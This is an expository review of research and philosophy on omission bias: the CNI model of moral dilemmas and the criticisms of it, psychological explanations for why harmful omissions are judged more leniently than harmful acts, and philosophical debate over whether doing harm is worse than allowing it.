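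Carmen Tanner and Douglas Medin disputed the finding in 2004. They used choices in which participants could show a bias toward acting as easily as a bias toward not acting, and found that protected values were associated with a preference for acting. This makes sense if a person who values a forest feels a duty to save it as well as a duty not to cut it down. It also fits reasonably well with Baron and Ritov's 2004 data, from which they concluded that people object mainly to causing harm directly, rather than to acting as such. Someone with that objection could refuse to destroy one forest and still be eager to save another.

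People may favour action when there is no sign of harm. *Are actions better than inactions* (Sunderrajan, 2021) reports four experiments in which participants with no other information rated actions more favourably than inactions and chose them more often, mainly because they assumed actions would have better outcomes. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the prospect of harm reverses this preference.

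### Estimating three tendencies at once

Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model of moral choices in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017). The model estimates how far people's answers follow consequences (C), how far they follow moral norms (N), and how far people prefer inaction regardless of both (I).

The method needs four versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, a hospital director has a patient, a foreign student, with a rare and very contagious virus. In two versions, the director could give her a drug that stops the virus spreading but will kill her, which a norm against killing forbids. In the other two, he could save her life by letting her out of quarantine and sending her home, which a norm of saving lives requires, but the virus may then spread. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and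 causes only stomach cramps in the other, which determines whether acting does more good than harm.

The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. An I of 0.5 means no general preference between action and inaction, and a higher I means a preference for inaction. The probability that someone acts in each version is as follows:

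| Version | What acting means | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Norm forbids acting, benefits exceed costs | Killing the student to stop a deadly virus | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| 2. Norm forbids acting, costs exceed benefits | Killing the student to stop stomach cramps | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| 3. Norm requires acting, benefits exceed costs | Saving the student at the risk of spreading stomach cramps | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
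| 4. Norm requires acting, costs exceed benefits | Saving the student at the risk of spreading a deadly virus | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |

Suppose people choose to act 45% of the time in version 1, 23% in version 2, 71% in version 3 and 49% in version 4. The first two equations differ only by C, so C = 0.45 − 0.23 = 0.22. The second and fourth differ by (1 − C)N, so (1 − C)N = 0.49 − 0.23 = 0.26. Dividing this by 1 − C, or 0.78, gives N = 0.33. The share of answers that follow neither consequences nor norms is 0.78 × 0.67, or about 0.52. In version 2, the 23% who act all come from this share, so 1 − I = 0.23 / 0.52 and I is about 0.56.

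The four rates from real answers never fit together this neatly, so a computer searches for the values of C, N and I that fit them best. The values in this example are the estimates for women in one of the 2017 studies, reprinted in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020). For men, the estimates were C = 0.19, N = 0.15 and I = 0.48. By the first equation, men would therefore act 55% of the time in version 1, compared with 45% for women.

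According to the model, men and women did not reliably differ in how much they cared about consequences, but the men were less sensitive to norms and less inclined towards inaction. A researcher who used only dilemmas like Version 1, which has the same form as the standard trolley dilemma, would probably conclude that men care more about consequences.

The general preference for inaction was modest and depended heavily on the question. Across the groups in the eight studies, I ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, so some groups leaned slightly towards acting. When participants judged whether the act was acceptable, I was 0.48 in one study and 0.44 in another, but it rose to 0.61 and 0.58 when they said whether they would do it themselves. This may be partly because calling an act acceptable doesn't commit anyone to doing it.

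### The dispute over the model

Baron and Goodwin's most damaging criticism concerns the two versions in which norms and consequences agree. In the worked example, 23% of people act in version 2, although norms and consequences both count against acting, and 29% do nothing in version 3, although both favour acting. They call these answers "perverse". If the rates fit the model exactly, I is the share of perverse answers that are inactions, which is 29 / (29 + 23), or 0.56. The estimate of a general preference for inaction therefore comes entirely from people who apparently chose to do more harm and break a norm.

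Baron and Goodwin think that most of these people either read the dilemma differently from the researchers or did not read it carefully. One participant in their experiments proposed flying in specialists from the student's home country, which would remove the dilemma. Baron and Goodwin also asked 100 people which option had the better outcome and which one a moral rule favoured. For two dilemmas from the original set, 26% to 40% of answers were perverse by the researchers' classification, but only 4% to 9% were perverse by the participants' own. The participants' figures are probably too low because, as Baron and Goodwin acknowledge, people seem to adjust their view of the norms and consequences to suit the choice they have made.

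Gawronski and colleagues reply that the model only describes how answers change when the dilemma changes, without assuming that people consciously think about norms. They add that many perverse answers would be bad for the model, since these would push C and N towards zero. This is true, but without any perverse answers there would be no way to estimate I. In a 2021 response, Baron and Goodwin repeat that the design needs a substantial number of perverse answers and that these depend on ambiguity in the dilemmas.

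The defenders also point out that the model fitted the data in 21 of their 23 published studies, but it could easily fit even if many participants understood the norms in ways the researchers never intended. With four rates and three unknowns, a good fit mainly requires that consequences make the same difference under both kinds of norm, as they do in the example (45 − 23 = 71 − 49).

Gawronski and colleagues found a fault in one of their six dilemmas, which concerns a ransom for an abducted journalist. Changing the norm in this dilemma made no reliable difference to the answers in six of the eight studies and had the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. They now advise researchers to drop the dilemma. When they dropped it themselves, 23 of their 24 comparisons between groups gave the same result as before.

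Another objection is that the order of the steps is arbitrary, since the model could just as well put norms before consequences and the data can't settle which order is right. Gawronski and colleagues accept this, but show that reversing the order leaves I unchanged and doesn't change the statistical conclusion in 21 of the 24 comparisons. One of the three exceptions is the comparison in the worked example, where putting norms first makes women reliably more sensitive to consequences than men (0.29 against 0.21). So neither order supports the idea that men care more about consequences, but whether women appear to care more depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

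The two sides come closest to agreeing on how to interpret the I parameter. Gawronski and colleagues concede that it could reflect an aversion to causing harm or merely a habit of responding in one way, and that their labels misleadingly suggested that only N involves moral norms. They also accept that norms against causing harm tend to be stronger than norms requiring people to prevent it, and they expect this imbalance to affect I. An I value above 0.5 may therefore come from a moral conviction that killing is worse than letting die, and the model provides no way to tell this from a plain dislike of acting.

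### Harm caused directly

Omission bias persists when it is separated from status quo bias and, in the 2004 data, from normality. But much of the remaining bias seems to be a reluctance to cause harm directly. Baron and Goodwin describe an earlier experiment in which one vaccine killed some children itself, while another failed to protect some children from the disease. Vaccinating was an act in both cases, and the number of deaths after vaccination was the same, yet participants were much more reluctant to use the vaccine that killed.

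Edward Royzman and Baron found something similar in 2002 with a story about a missile heading for a large airliner. A commander can save the airliner by moving a small plane into the missile's path, or by telling the airliner to turn, in which case the missile will hit a small plane behind it. Participants preferred turning the airliner, although both options are acts that sacrifice a small plane. They strongly preferred doing nothing to moving the small plane, but only slightly preferred doing nothing to turning the airliner.

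That slight preference is roughly what one would expect from the part of omission bias that concerns inaction itself. Baron and Goodwin divide this part into a bias toward whatever happens by default and the amplification of reactions to acts. Both count against an act that makes things worse, but when an act makes things better, amplification favors acting while the default bias still favors inaction. Amplification is sometimes stronger, which leaves people with a small preference for acting.

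## Why people judge omissions more leniently

If much of omission bias is a reluctance to cause harm directly, what people count as causing something may partly explain it. Psychologists have also proposed explanations based on how people imagine alternatives, weigh losses, apply rules that usually work, and avoid punishment.

### Another cause in view

People tend to give one cause less weight when they can see another, which psychologists call causal discounting. When John keeps quiet about the salad dressing, Lendl has already ordered it, so Lendl's own choice is an obvious cause of his stomach ache. If John therefore seems to have caused less of the harm, he will also seem less to blame.

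Spranca and colleagues asked their participants directly about causation. Of the 26 who condemned John's acts more than his omissions and gave clear answers about causation, 22 thought he played a larger causal role when he spoke and that this justified their ratings. Of the 15 who made no moral distinction, 9 saw no causal difference either and gave that as their reason. One participant wrote that when John stays silent, "he just lets it grow", as if someone else had started the harm.

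These participants may have condemned John first and looked for a reason afterwards. Cushman and Young (2011) instead propose that the causal judgment comes first. If moral judgments derive from causal judgments, people should also see acts as more causal than omissions in stories with no moral content. In their example, John rolls a ball towards some bowling pins, while Jane stands by and lets a ball roll towards them. Nobody has done anything wrong, but people may still think John did more to knock the pins over.

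Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019), in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, found with 806 participants that people see actions as causing an outcome more than inaction does, even when the outcome is the same. In one of their stories, Ned's motorboat will start only if the motor is in the lock position. He either finds it out of position and moves it, or finds it in position and leaves it there. He then turns the key and the boat starts. Across three such stories, participants rated their agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the outcome happened because of what the person did or didn't do. The average was 6.25 for actions and 5.75 for inaction.

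One explanation is that acts transfer force to their effects and inaction doesn't. Henne and colleagues suggest instead that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, and that they find it easier to imagine someone not doing what he did than doing what he didn't do. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used cases of overdetermination, in which either of two conditions is enough for the outcome and both hold. In this version of the boat story, the boat starts if the motor is in the lock position or the gear is in neutral, and the gear is already in neutral. If force explained the difference, moving the motor should still seem more causal than leaving it alone. But agreement that it caused the boat to start fell to 2.72 for acts and only to 4.11 for inaction, so people now judged inaction to be more causal. A second experiment with 1,695 people and new stories found the same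 reversal.

The researchers explain the reversal by the questions people ask in each case. When Ned moves the motor, people may imagine him not moving it. If they do, they ask whether moving it was necessary for the boat to start, and it wasn't. When he leaves the motor alone, they are less likely to imagine an alternative, so they ask whether the motor's position was sufficient to start the boat, and it was.

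The motorboat story allows a simpler reading, though. When Ned moves the motor, the boat was going to start anyway, so his act is clearly redundant. When he leaves it in place, both conditions hold from the beginning and neither is obviously redundant. Henne and colleagues also found no direct evidence that people imagine the alternatives. When they asked people how relevant the alternatives seemed, the answers in the ordinary stories did not depend on whether Ned had acted. Henne and colleagues expect moral judgments to reverse in overdetermined cases too, but leave this for future work.

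Causal judgments also depend on norms. If nobody waters some plants and they die, everybody failed to water them, but people single out the person who had promised to do it as the cause. *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) cites *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) as evidence. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* (DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban) cites research in which moral judgments changed people's views of causation and intention. So the strong association in the tennis story doesn't show that causal judgments produce moral ones, and each probably influences the other.

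### Imagining not having acted

The idea that people can more easily imagine undoing an act than an omission comes from norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller published in 1986. They argued that an event provokes stronger feelings when its cause is abnormal, meaning that alternatives to that cause come easily to mind. For example, a driver who has an accident on an unusual route home can easily imagine having taken the usual one. Someone who has acted can likewise easily imagine not acting, which makes a bad result feel worse.

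Norm theory predicts that people react more strongly to acts than to omissions, so good acts should earn extra credit just as bad acts earn extra blame. Research on feelings roughly supports this. Landman reported in 1987 that people expected more joy from a good outcome if it came from acting, and the shareholder experiment showed a similar tendency.

The evidence is weaker when people judge decisions. Baron and Ritov asked students to compare two people who reached the same result, one by acting and the other by doing nothing. The stories concerned a pension fund and a trade policy that affected unemployment. When the result was the better of two possible outcomes, the students expected the person who acted to feel better, but they did not reliably rate that person's decision as better. People who judged the runaway train story were also divided over whether the helpful act deserved extra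 credit.

Feldman and colleagues also point out that Kahneman and Miller never explained why inaction should be more normal than action. And if stronger regret explained the harsher judgment of John's acts, participants in the replication by Jamison and colleagues should have attributed more regret to him when he spoke, but they tended to attribute less. Norm theory therefore seems to explain how people expect to feel about their decisions better than it explains how they judge wrongdoing.

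### Losses measured from inaction

People generally give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, a tendency known as loss aversion. This could produce omission bias if they measure gains and losses from the outcome of doing nothing, called the inaction baseline. They would then see an act that makes things worse as a loss, and a failure to make things better as only a missed gain.

The vaccine experiment shows how this might work. Suppose people count deaths from the vaccine separately from deaths from flu. Vaccinating prevents 10 flu deaths per 10,000 children but causes *x* vaccine deaths. If people multiply the harm by a harm weight, *w*, before comparing it with the benefit, they will vaccinate only if *x* is less than 10/*w*. A harm weight of 2 gives a limit of 5 deaths, about the average among the reluctant participants.

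Some people would accept no vaccine deaths at all, which can't be explained by giving harm caused by action any finite extra weight. But a weight of 2 is already too high for most participants in the medical experiment by Spranca and colleagues, where the treatment replaced a 20% risk of brain damage with a 15% risk. Doubling the 15% risk gives 30%, so participants should have preferred doing nothing, but they did in only 13% of those comparisons.

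Baron and Ritov ran five experiments in 1994 to find out what reference point people use when they judge outcomes as good or bad. Earlier studies had left open the possibility that people compare outcomes with the status quo and pay more attention to acts than to omissions. If so, acting should look especially bad when both options are worse than the status quo and especially good when both are better.

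In their second experiment, the researchers tested this by changing the status quo while keeping the options the same. Participants imagined choosing between staying in their pension fund, which would earn 8% next year, and switching to a new fund, which would earn 9%. Their fund was currently earning either 7%, which made both options gains, or 10%, which made both losses. Other versions swapped the outcomes of staying and switching. The trade policy questions used the same percentages for unemployment. The 63 participants rated how advisable each option was and how they would feel about it afterwards.

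Whether an outcome was a gain or a loss relative to the status quo made no reliable difference to omission bias, which was stronger for losses in 47% of participants and for gains in 42%. The bias depended instead on how the outcome compared with the alternative, because participants favoured inaction more when it led to the worse of the two results.

In a new version of the vaccine experiment with 41 participants, about a fifth said they would probably not vaccinate even if the vaccine killed only 1 child in 10,000 and the flu killed 10. The status quo did appear to matter here, since participants were slightly more willing to vaccinate when the flu had killed more children in the past, although the forecast for the coming year was the same. But in a follow-up, several people said they had used past deaths to predict future ones, despite being told that the forecast was accurate. Baron and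 Ritov therefore doubt that the status quo had any real effect on the bias.

Loss aversion and norm theory both compare outcomes with inaction, but they lead to different predictions about whether people will prefer inaction overall. Suppose an act is equally likely to make things better or worse by 10 points. In norm theory, extra credit for the good outcome can cancel out extra blame for the bad one, leaving no overall preference for inaction. If loss aversion makes harms count twice as much as benefits, the good outcome is worth 10 and the bad one −20, so acting is worth −5 on average, compared with zero for inaction.

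The results on this point are inconsistent. In the second experiment, participants preferred inaction overall in the pension questions but not in the unemployment questions. In the third, they did so in both stories when judging decisions, but in neither when predicting feelings. The fifth experiment asked 89 people about a cholesterol medication that a pharmacy would keep supplying unless the patient asked for a change. Of these participants, 44% favoured inaction overall and 22% favoured acting.

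Baron and Ritov also looked for more direct evidence that people judge outcomes relative to what would happen if they did nothing. If people do, the average rating of the two options should be higher when inaction leads to the worse result, because acting then counts as a gain. The ratings below are from the cholesterol questions, for a patient or doctor starting from a level 50% above normal.

| What doing nothing leads to | Rating for doing nothing | Rating for switching | Average |
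|---|---|---|---|
| Worse result (40% above normal) | 1 | 72 | 36.5 |
| Better result (30% above normal) | 68 | −14 | 27 |

The averages differ in the predicted direction, but this isn't independent evidence, because the test is arithmetically the same as the one for whether omission bias is stronger for worse results. The sums of the two rows differ by 73 − 54 = 19. Inaction's advantage is 1 − (−14) = 15 points for the worse result and 68 − 72 = −4 for the better one, which is also a difference of 19. In a separate test, people rated inaction at exactly zero barely more often than acting (3.4% against 2.7%).

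Baron and Ritov concluded that norm theory and loss aversion could explain most of their results. They added that a simple rule would explain them nearly as well: avoid acts that cause harm compared with doing nothing, even if the benefits make up for the harm. They could not explain why people sometimes preferred inaction even when it led to the better result.

### A good rule carried too far

Judging omissions more leniently could be a useful rule in ordinary life, where harmful acts usually reveal more about intentions than harmful omissions do. Spranca and colleagues suggest that people learn to excuse omissions for this reason and go on excusing them even when the intention is clear. They compare this to a pupil who learns that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height and then wrongly applies that formula to a trapezoid. Colombo (2024) similarly describes the doing/allowing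 distinction as a rule of thumb that usually helps people make quick moral judgments but can mislead them in unfamiliar, controversial or poorly described cases.

If this is right, the usual signs of innocence should influence people even when they know the agent is guilty, and there is some evidence that they do. In one story by Spranca and colleagues, an angry man could stop his neighbour's car from rolling down a hill but doesn't. Twelve of 20 participants thought it morally relevant that he would have behaved the same way if he hadn't known he could stop it. That would be a good reason to excuse an ordinary bystander, but this man knew he could stop the car.

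The explanation that people overextend a sensible rule is hard to refute, because a researcher can usually think of a rule that fits the observed judgments. It also has to account for people who still distinguish acts from omissions after comparing the cases and writing out their reasons. Spranca and colleagues suggest that convenience may be involved, since people who feel responsible only for the harm they do needn't worry about failing to help. But convenience can't explain why participants also leaned towards inaction when they imagined themselves as the patient.

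Handfield and colleagues tested another possible origin of the rule, that punishing acts is usually more efficient than punishing omissions. If someone drops litter on a beach, punishing the act means punishing one person, while punishing the omission means punishing everyone nearby who could have picked it up. In their game, one player could gain money by pressing a red button that cost a victim three times as much. Either of two other players could undo the loss by pressing a green button at their own expense. The harm therefore required one act and two omissions. In another version it required two acts and one omission, which made punishing the omission more efficient.

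Players still preferred to punish acts in the second version and responded only modestly to the change in efficiency, as one would expect if they were following a rule that normally works. But many players also punished omissions, especially those who thought it equally fair to punish both. So the players weren't all following the same rule, and their punishments partly reflected their views about fairness.

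### Leaving no evidence

Accusing someone is risky if nobody else supports the accusation. DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission effect in moral cognition*, propose that people condemn omissions less because omissions leave little material evidence of wrongdoing. Bystanders may have seen John recommend the dressing, but they can't easily tell whether his silence was deliberate.

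This explanation predicts that people will condemn an omission as harshly as an act if it leaves clear evidence of a choice. The researchers therefore described perpetrators who could have rescued a victim but instead "opted out" by pressing a button. The victim would clearly have died whether or not they pressed it. Participants judged these perpetrators as harshly as others who had directly caused a death.

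This is a serious problem for the view that omissions seem less bad only because they seem to cause less, since pressing the button caused nothing. But it is less clear that evidence made the difference. A person who presses a button to refuse a rescue has obviously noticed the victim and made a decision, while someone who does nothing may have frozen or failed to decide. Although the stories kept intentions the same, readers may still have doubted the intentions of the person who did nothing, and the button may have removed that doubt.

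Spranca and colleagues found that how easily others could detect a wrong hardly affected how participants judged it. In one story, a shopper takes somebody else's $20 from a counter. Only 4 of 27 participants thought this was worse if people nearby could see it, and in the next experiment 1 of 20 did. However, these comparisons were between two acts rather than between an act and an omission, and people may respond to evidence without regarding it as a moral reason.

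The prospect of punishment better explains people's own choices. In *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) let one player take either 10 or 90 cents of another player's dollar. If the taker let a 15-second timer run out, the taker got 85 cents and the owner got nothing, which was worse for both than if the taker had taken 90 cents. Even so, 28% of takers let the timer run out when no one could punish them, and 51% did when a third player could. In a second experiment that also allowed an equal split, the share rose from 21% without the threat of punishment to 49% with it.

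The takers had good reason to expect leniency. In the first experiment, punishers deducted an average of 14 cents for letting the timer run out and 21 cents for taking 90 cents. When takers had to choose the 85-cent option actively, punishers deducted 30 cents. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* found no preference for selfish inaction, perhaps partly because nobody in its experiments could punish the players.

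Baron objected in a blog post, *Is the act-omission distinction strategic?* (2011), that a taker who lets the timer run out may have been confused or slow, so punishers had reason to think the omission was less intentional. He also argued that fear of punishment can't explain the vaccination studies, since a parent is more likely to be punished for refusing a vaccine than for accepting one. His most important point is that even if takers are being strategic, that doesn't explain why punishers are lenient. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban accept that choices and judgments may need different explanations, and suggest that the leniency might be strategic too.

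### Automatic or reasoned

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) found that most people can state the distinction between acts and omissions when asked to justify their judgments, so people may be applying a rule deliberately. Alternatively, people may condemn harmful acts automatically but have to make an effort to condemn harmful omissions as much.

In *Judgment before principle*, Cushman, Murray and colleagues (2011) tested whether omission bias is deliberate or automatic by scanning the brains of 35 people as they judged 12 harmful acts and 12 harmful omissions. Each participant saw only one version of each story, so they couldn't compare an act directly with the matching omission. If people apply a rule deliberately, those with the strongest bias should show the most activity in brain regions associated with controlled reasoning. If the bias is automatic, those with the weakest bias should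 show the most activity there, because they are overriding it.

The results favoured the explanation that omission bias is automatic. Judging omissions produced more brain activity than judging acts in nine regions, many of them part of a network associated with controlled reasoning. In all nine, participants with a larger increase for omissions tended to show less omission bias. The size of the bias varied between participants mainly because they differed in how harshly they judged omissions.

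This evidence is suggestive but limited. The researchers excluded six people from the group analysis, and the correlation was statistically reliable in only two of the nine regions (*r* = −0.39 and −0.37). Activity in these regions is also an indirect sign of what someone is thinking. Reflection doesn't always remove the bias, as the written reasons in the tennis experiment showed. An automatic reaction could produce the first judgment, which some people then endorse on reflection and others override. That origin would not settle whether the judgment is justified.

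### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible. The counterfactual account of causation and norm theory both assume that people can imagine undoing an act more easily than an omission. People may also learn to treat perceived causation as one of the signs of guilt, which would make it one way they overextend a good rule. Norm theory and loss aversion conflict over whether good acts should make up for bad ones, but both could hold if norm theory mainly describes feelings and loss aversion mainly describes decisions.

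The best-supported explanation for the difference in moral judgments is that people see omissions as causing harm less than actions do. People give this reason when explaining their judgments, and the same asymmetry appears in stories with no moral content. For choices such as vaccination, the evidence suggests that people are reluctant to make anyone worse off than they would have been if nothing had been done. It doesn't show whether this reluctance comes from loss aversion or from a rule against doing harm. Fear of punishment explains why people sometimes choose omissions, but this explanation assumes that others already judge omissions leniently.

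The button experiment shows that causation can't fully explain the moral judgments. The result fits more easily with the idea that people overextend a rule about intention, because pressing a button to refuse a rescue makes the person's decision unmistakable.

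## Whether doing harm is worse than allowing it

People may excuse omissions out of habit or convenience and still be right to do so. Many philosophers think they often are right, based on the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which holds that doing harm requires a stronger justification than allowing the same harm.

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (Woollard, 2024) introduces the doctrine with a rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital. On the way he sees a third man stuck in the path of a rolling boulder. If he stops to help, the two will die, and it seems permissible to drive on. Now suppose the boulder is blocking the road and he can get through only by pushing it downhill onto the third man. Two men live and one dies, just as before, but pushing the boulder seems wrong. Woollard argues that anyone who rejects the doctrine has to revise ordinary morality drastically,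 accepting either that people may kill to protect their personal projects or that they must constantly make sacrifices to save others' lives.

### Switching off a ventilator

The distinction between doing and allowing harm differs from the distinction between acts and omissions. Suppose a ventilator is keeping a patient alive. In one case, the patient's enemy sneaks into the hospital and switches it off, and in another, a doctor switches it off with official approval. Both act, and both change what would otherwise have happened. But McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, held that the enemy kills the patient while the doctor only allows him to die.

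McMahan explains the difference by arguing that the doctor is withdrawing help and the enemy isn't. On his account, someone who removes a barrier to harm merely allows the harm if he provided the barrier himself and it either needs more from him to keep working or hasn't started working yet. Otherwise he does harm. One person can also act on behalf of another, which would cover a doctor who switches off a machine that a colleague set up. The same rule applies if a man's accountant misunderstands him and is about to give away a tenth of the man's income to save people in a poor village. If the man phones to stop the payment, he only allows the villagers to die, even though he acts.

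Critics suspect that people are reacting to the enemy's malice. Samuel Rickless argued in 2011 that anyone who removes a barrier to harm is allowing the harm, even a passer-by who takes a safety net from under one falling person to catch five others. Woollard answers with two cases in which the motive is the same. In both, a man needs a net to save his wife from a burning building, but someone else is about to fall into the net. Taking it seems to be a refusal to help if the net is his own, but killing if it belongs to the person falling.

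For Woollard (2013), whether removing a barrier to harm counts as doing or allowing harm depends partly on who owns the barrier. *If This Is My Body* gives a case that doesn't fit McMahan's rule. For over a year, villagers have been living on the interest from a man's bank account, which reaches them automatically. The aid is already working and needs nothing more from him, so by McMahan's rule he would do harm by withdrawing the money. Woollard thinks he would only allow harm, because the money is his.

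Ownership is partly a moral matter, though, so relying on it may be circular. Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reported in 2008 that people's moral views affect whether they classify behaviour as doing or allowing. If people call switching off the ventilator "killing" because they already condemn it, that label cannot justify the condemnation.

Other philosophers put the removal of barriers to harm in a third category, which Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call enabling harm. Barry and Øverland argue that people should sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it.

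In most experiments on omission bias, the harmful acts count as doing harm and the harmful omissions count as allowing it. The soldier who stands still in front of the antenna is an exception, because he omits to move but arguably blocks the message himself.

### The cousins in the bath

*Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975) makes the best-known argument against the doctrine. In 1973 the American Medical Association had adopted a statement that condemned mercy killing but accepted that patients or their families could choose to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. Rachels objected that a patient who dies because treatment stops may suffer longer than one who gets a lethal injection. He also denied that killing is in itself worse than letting die, and offered two cases as evidence.

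Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones stands to gain in the same way from his own cousin's death. He enters the bathroom with the same plan, but just then the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary.

The argument has three premises:

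1. If killing is in itself worse than letting die, it is worse in every pair of cases that differ in no other way.
2. Smith's case and Jones's case differ in no other way.
3. Smith behaves no worse than Jones.

Rachels concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He thinks people believe otherwise because most killings they hear about are murders, while most cases of letting die they hear about involve humane doctors. He applied the same view to famine in *Killing and Starving to Death*, arguing that letting people die is just as bad as killing them.

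Michael Tooley had reached a similar conclusion in 1972 from a general principle. He held that stopping a process that would otherwise lead to some result is morally equivalent to not starting it, provided that the motive is the same, stopping it takes hardly any effort, and nothing else of moral importance depends on the choice. By the same reasoning, someone who leaves a deadly process running when he could easily stop it is as bad as someone who starts one. Anna and Ben would then be equally bad, since both want the seedlings dead and neither would have to do more than flip a switch.

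Tooley's conditions exclude the usual reasons for thinking killing worse than letting die, such as the killer's motive and the greater burden of a rescue. He concludes that no moral difference remains. Defenders of the doctrine reject this conclusion because they think the victim of a killing has a complaint that a person left to die does not have.

In *An Irrelevant Consideration* (1994), Tooley imagines a machine with two children inside, John and Mary. If someone presses a button, John dies and Mary lives. If nobody presses it, Mary dies and John lives. Tooley would toss a coin to decide. Frances Kamm's version of the trolley problem, with five people on each track, suggests the opposite. She thinks a bystander clearly must not divert the trolley, whereas he could do as he liked if killing were no worse than letting die. The two cases have much the same structure, so anyone who agrees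 with both Tooley and Kamm must be responding to something besides the difference between doing and allowing.

### Objections to the bathtub argument

Kamm rejects the third premise. She thinks that if killing one of the men would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Richard Trammell suggested in 1975 that both men's malice is so shocking that readers can't detect any smaller difference between them.

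The tennis experiments are a rough test of the third premise, though for a much lesser harm. When Lendl orders the harmful dressing just as John is about to recommend it, John is in much the same position as Jones. Most of the people who saw no difference in intention agreed with Rachels, though nearly a third still thought recommending the dressing was worse.

Scott Hill objected to the second premise in 2018. Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, whereas Smith could not have merely let his cousin die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and kills him anyway. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than either Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. But someone who kills when he could get the same result by waiting seems to want to kill for its own sake, which could also explain why he seems worse.

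Shelly Kagan attacked the first premise in 1988, although he is a critic of the doctrine. He argued that the premise depends on the assumption that an act's moral status is a sum in which each factor always contributes the same amount. Suppose a death counts as −100 and killing adds −20. Killing would then be worse by 20 in every matched pair, and a single pair in which it was no worse would show that killing adds nothing. But factors may combine in other ways. For example, if killing doubles the weight of the victim's objection to dying, it is no worse than letting die when the victim doesn't object.

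Kagan called this mistake the additive fallacy. He also pointed out that other matched pairs give the opposite result. For example, pushing a boulder onto a man seems much worse than leaving him in the path of one. If a single pair could settle whether killing is worse in itself, different pairs would prove both that it never is and that it always is, which is impossible.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that the fault lies only in a naive kind of addition. On the naive version, the value of two facts together is the value of the first plus the value of the second. But a fact combined with itself is just the same fact, so its value would have to be twice itself, which is possible only if its value is zero. Nothing would then have any value. A more careful version counts any overlap only once:

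value of (X and Y) = value of X + value of (not-X or Y)

Brown's example is Kant's view that it is better for a virtuous person to be happy but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. The naive version rules this out, because happiness would have to add the same amount of value in both cases. The careful version allows it, and would also allow killing to matter in one setting but not in another. This makes Kagan's diagnosis more precise, but Rachels's argument still fails because its first premise depends on the naive version.

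Heidi Malm and Duncan Purves have defended arguments from matched cases against these criticisms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Critics of the doctrine can also fairly ask its defenders to explain why killing would matter on the mountain road but not in the bathroom.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, answers that the doctrine is about how much it takes to justify harm, rather than how bad unjustified harm is. He compares people's right against the police entering their homes with their right against other citizens doing so. The police can more easily have a good enough reason to enter, but if they break in without one, it is at least as bad as when anyone else does. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so it makes no difference that Smith would have needed a stronger one.

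This is the most convincing of the replies, but it offers little support to the people who condemned John more for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet. Winning a tennis match justifies neither act, and if Quinn is right, the fact that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it is then no reason to think recommending the dressing was worse.

### Counting the ways to move

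Some critics think the distinction has no moral weight once it is defined. A natural test is whether the harm would have happened without the agent, which was also the feature that mattered most reliably in the last experiment by Spranca and colleagues. Kagan gives a counterexample in which a king's younger son squanders his inheritance and starves when his elder brother, now king, refuses him food. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger one would have inherited the throne and had enough to eat. By this test the new king does harm, but he clearly only lets his brother die.

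The test can also wrongly count doing harm as allowing it. Frances Howard-Snyder describes an SS officer who tortures someone to death when a colleague would have done exactly the same in his absence. By the test, he merely allows the death.

Jonathan Bennett objects that passing the test is no excuse. Someone who doesn't exist has nothing to do with a harm, whereas someone who stands by could have prevented it and chose not to. In his own account, set out most fully in *The Act Itself* (1995), an agent is positively relevant to a result if most of the ways he could have moved would not have led to it, and negatively relevant if most of them would have. Most of the ways Anna could have moved would have left the heater on, so she is positively relevant to the death of the seedlings, while Ben is negatively relevant because most of his possible movements would have left it off.

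Bennett concludes that this difference has no moral weight, and it is hard to see why the number of harmless alternatives should matter in itself. He thinks the difference seems to matter because avoiding a harm is usually easy when most ways of moving would avoid it, and may take effort when only a few would. When avoiding the harm is equally easy, as it is for Anna and Ben, he sees no moral difference. If he is right, the distinction is also no reason against killing one person to save five, and any objection would have to rest on something else.

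Two kinds of counterexample suggest that Bennett misclassifies some cases of doing and allowing harm. The first comes from Quinn. In one version, if Henry keeps perfectly still, dust will settle on a tiny electric circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Almost any movement would prevent this, so Bennett has to count Henry's stillness as positively relevant, although Henry seems only to let Bill die. In a second version, a motion detector will set off the bomb if Henry moves at all. Nearly everything Henry could do would kill Bill, so Bennett has to count waving an arm as negatively relevant. Quinn thinks Henry may keep still in the first version if that is necessary to save five other people, but may not move in the second for the same purpose.

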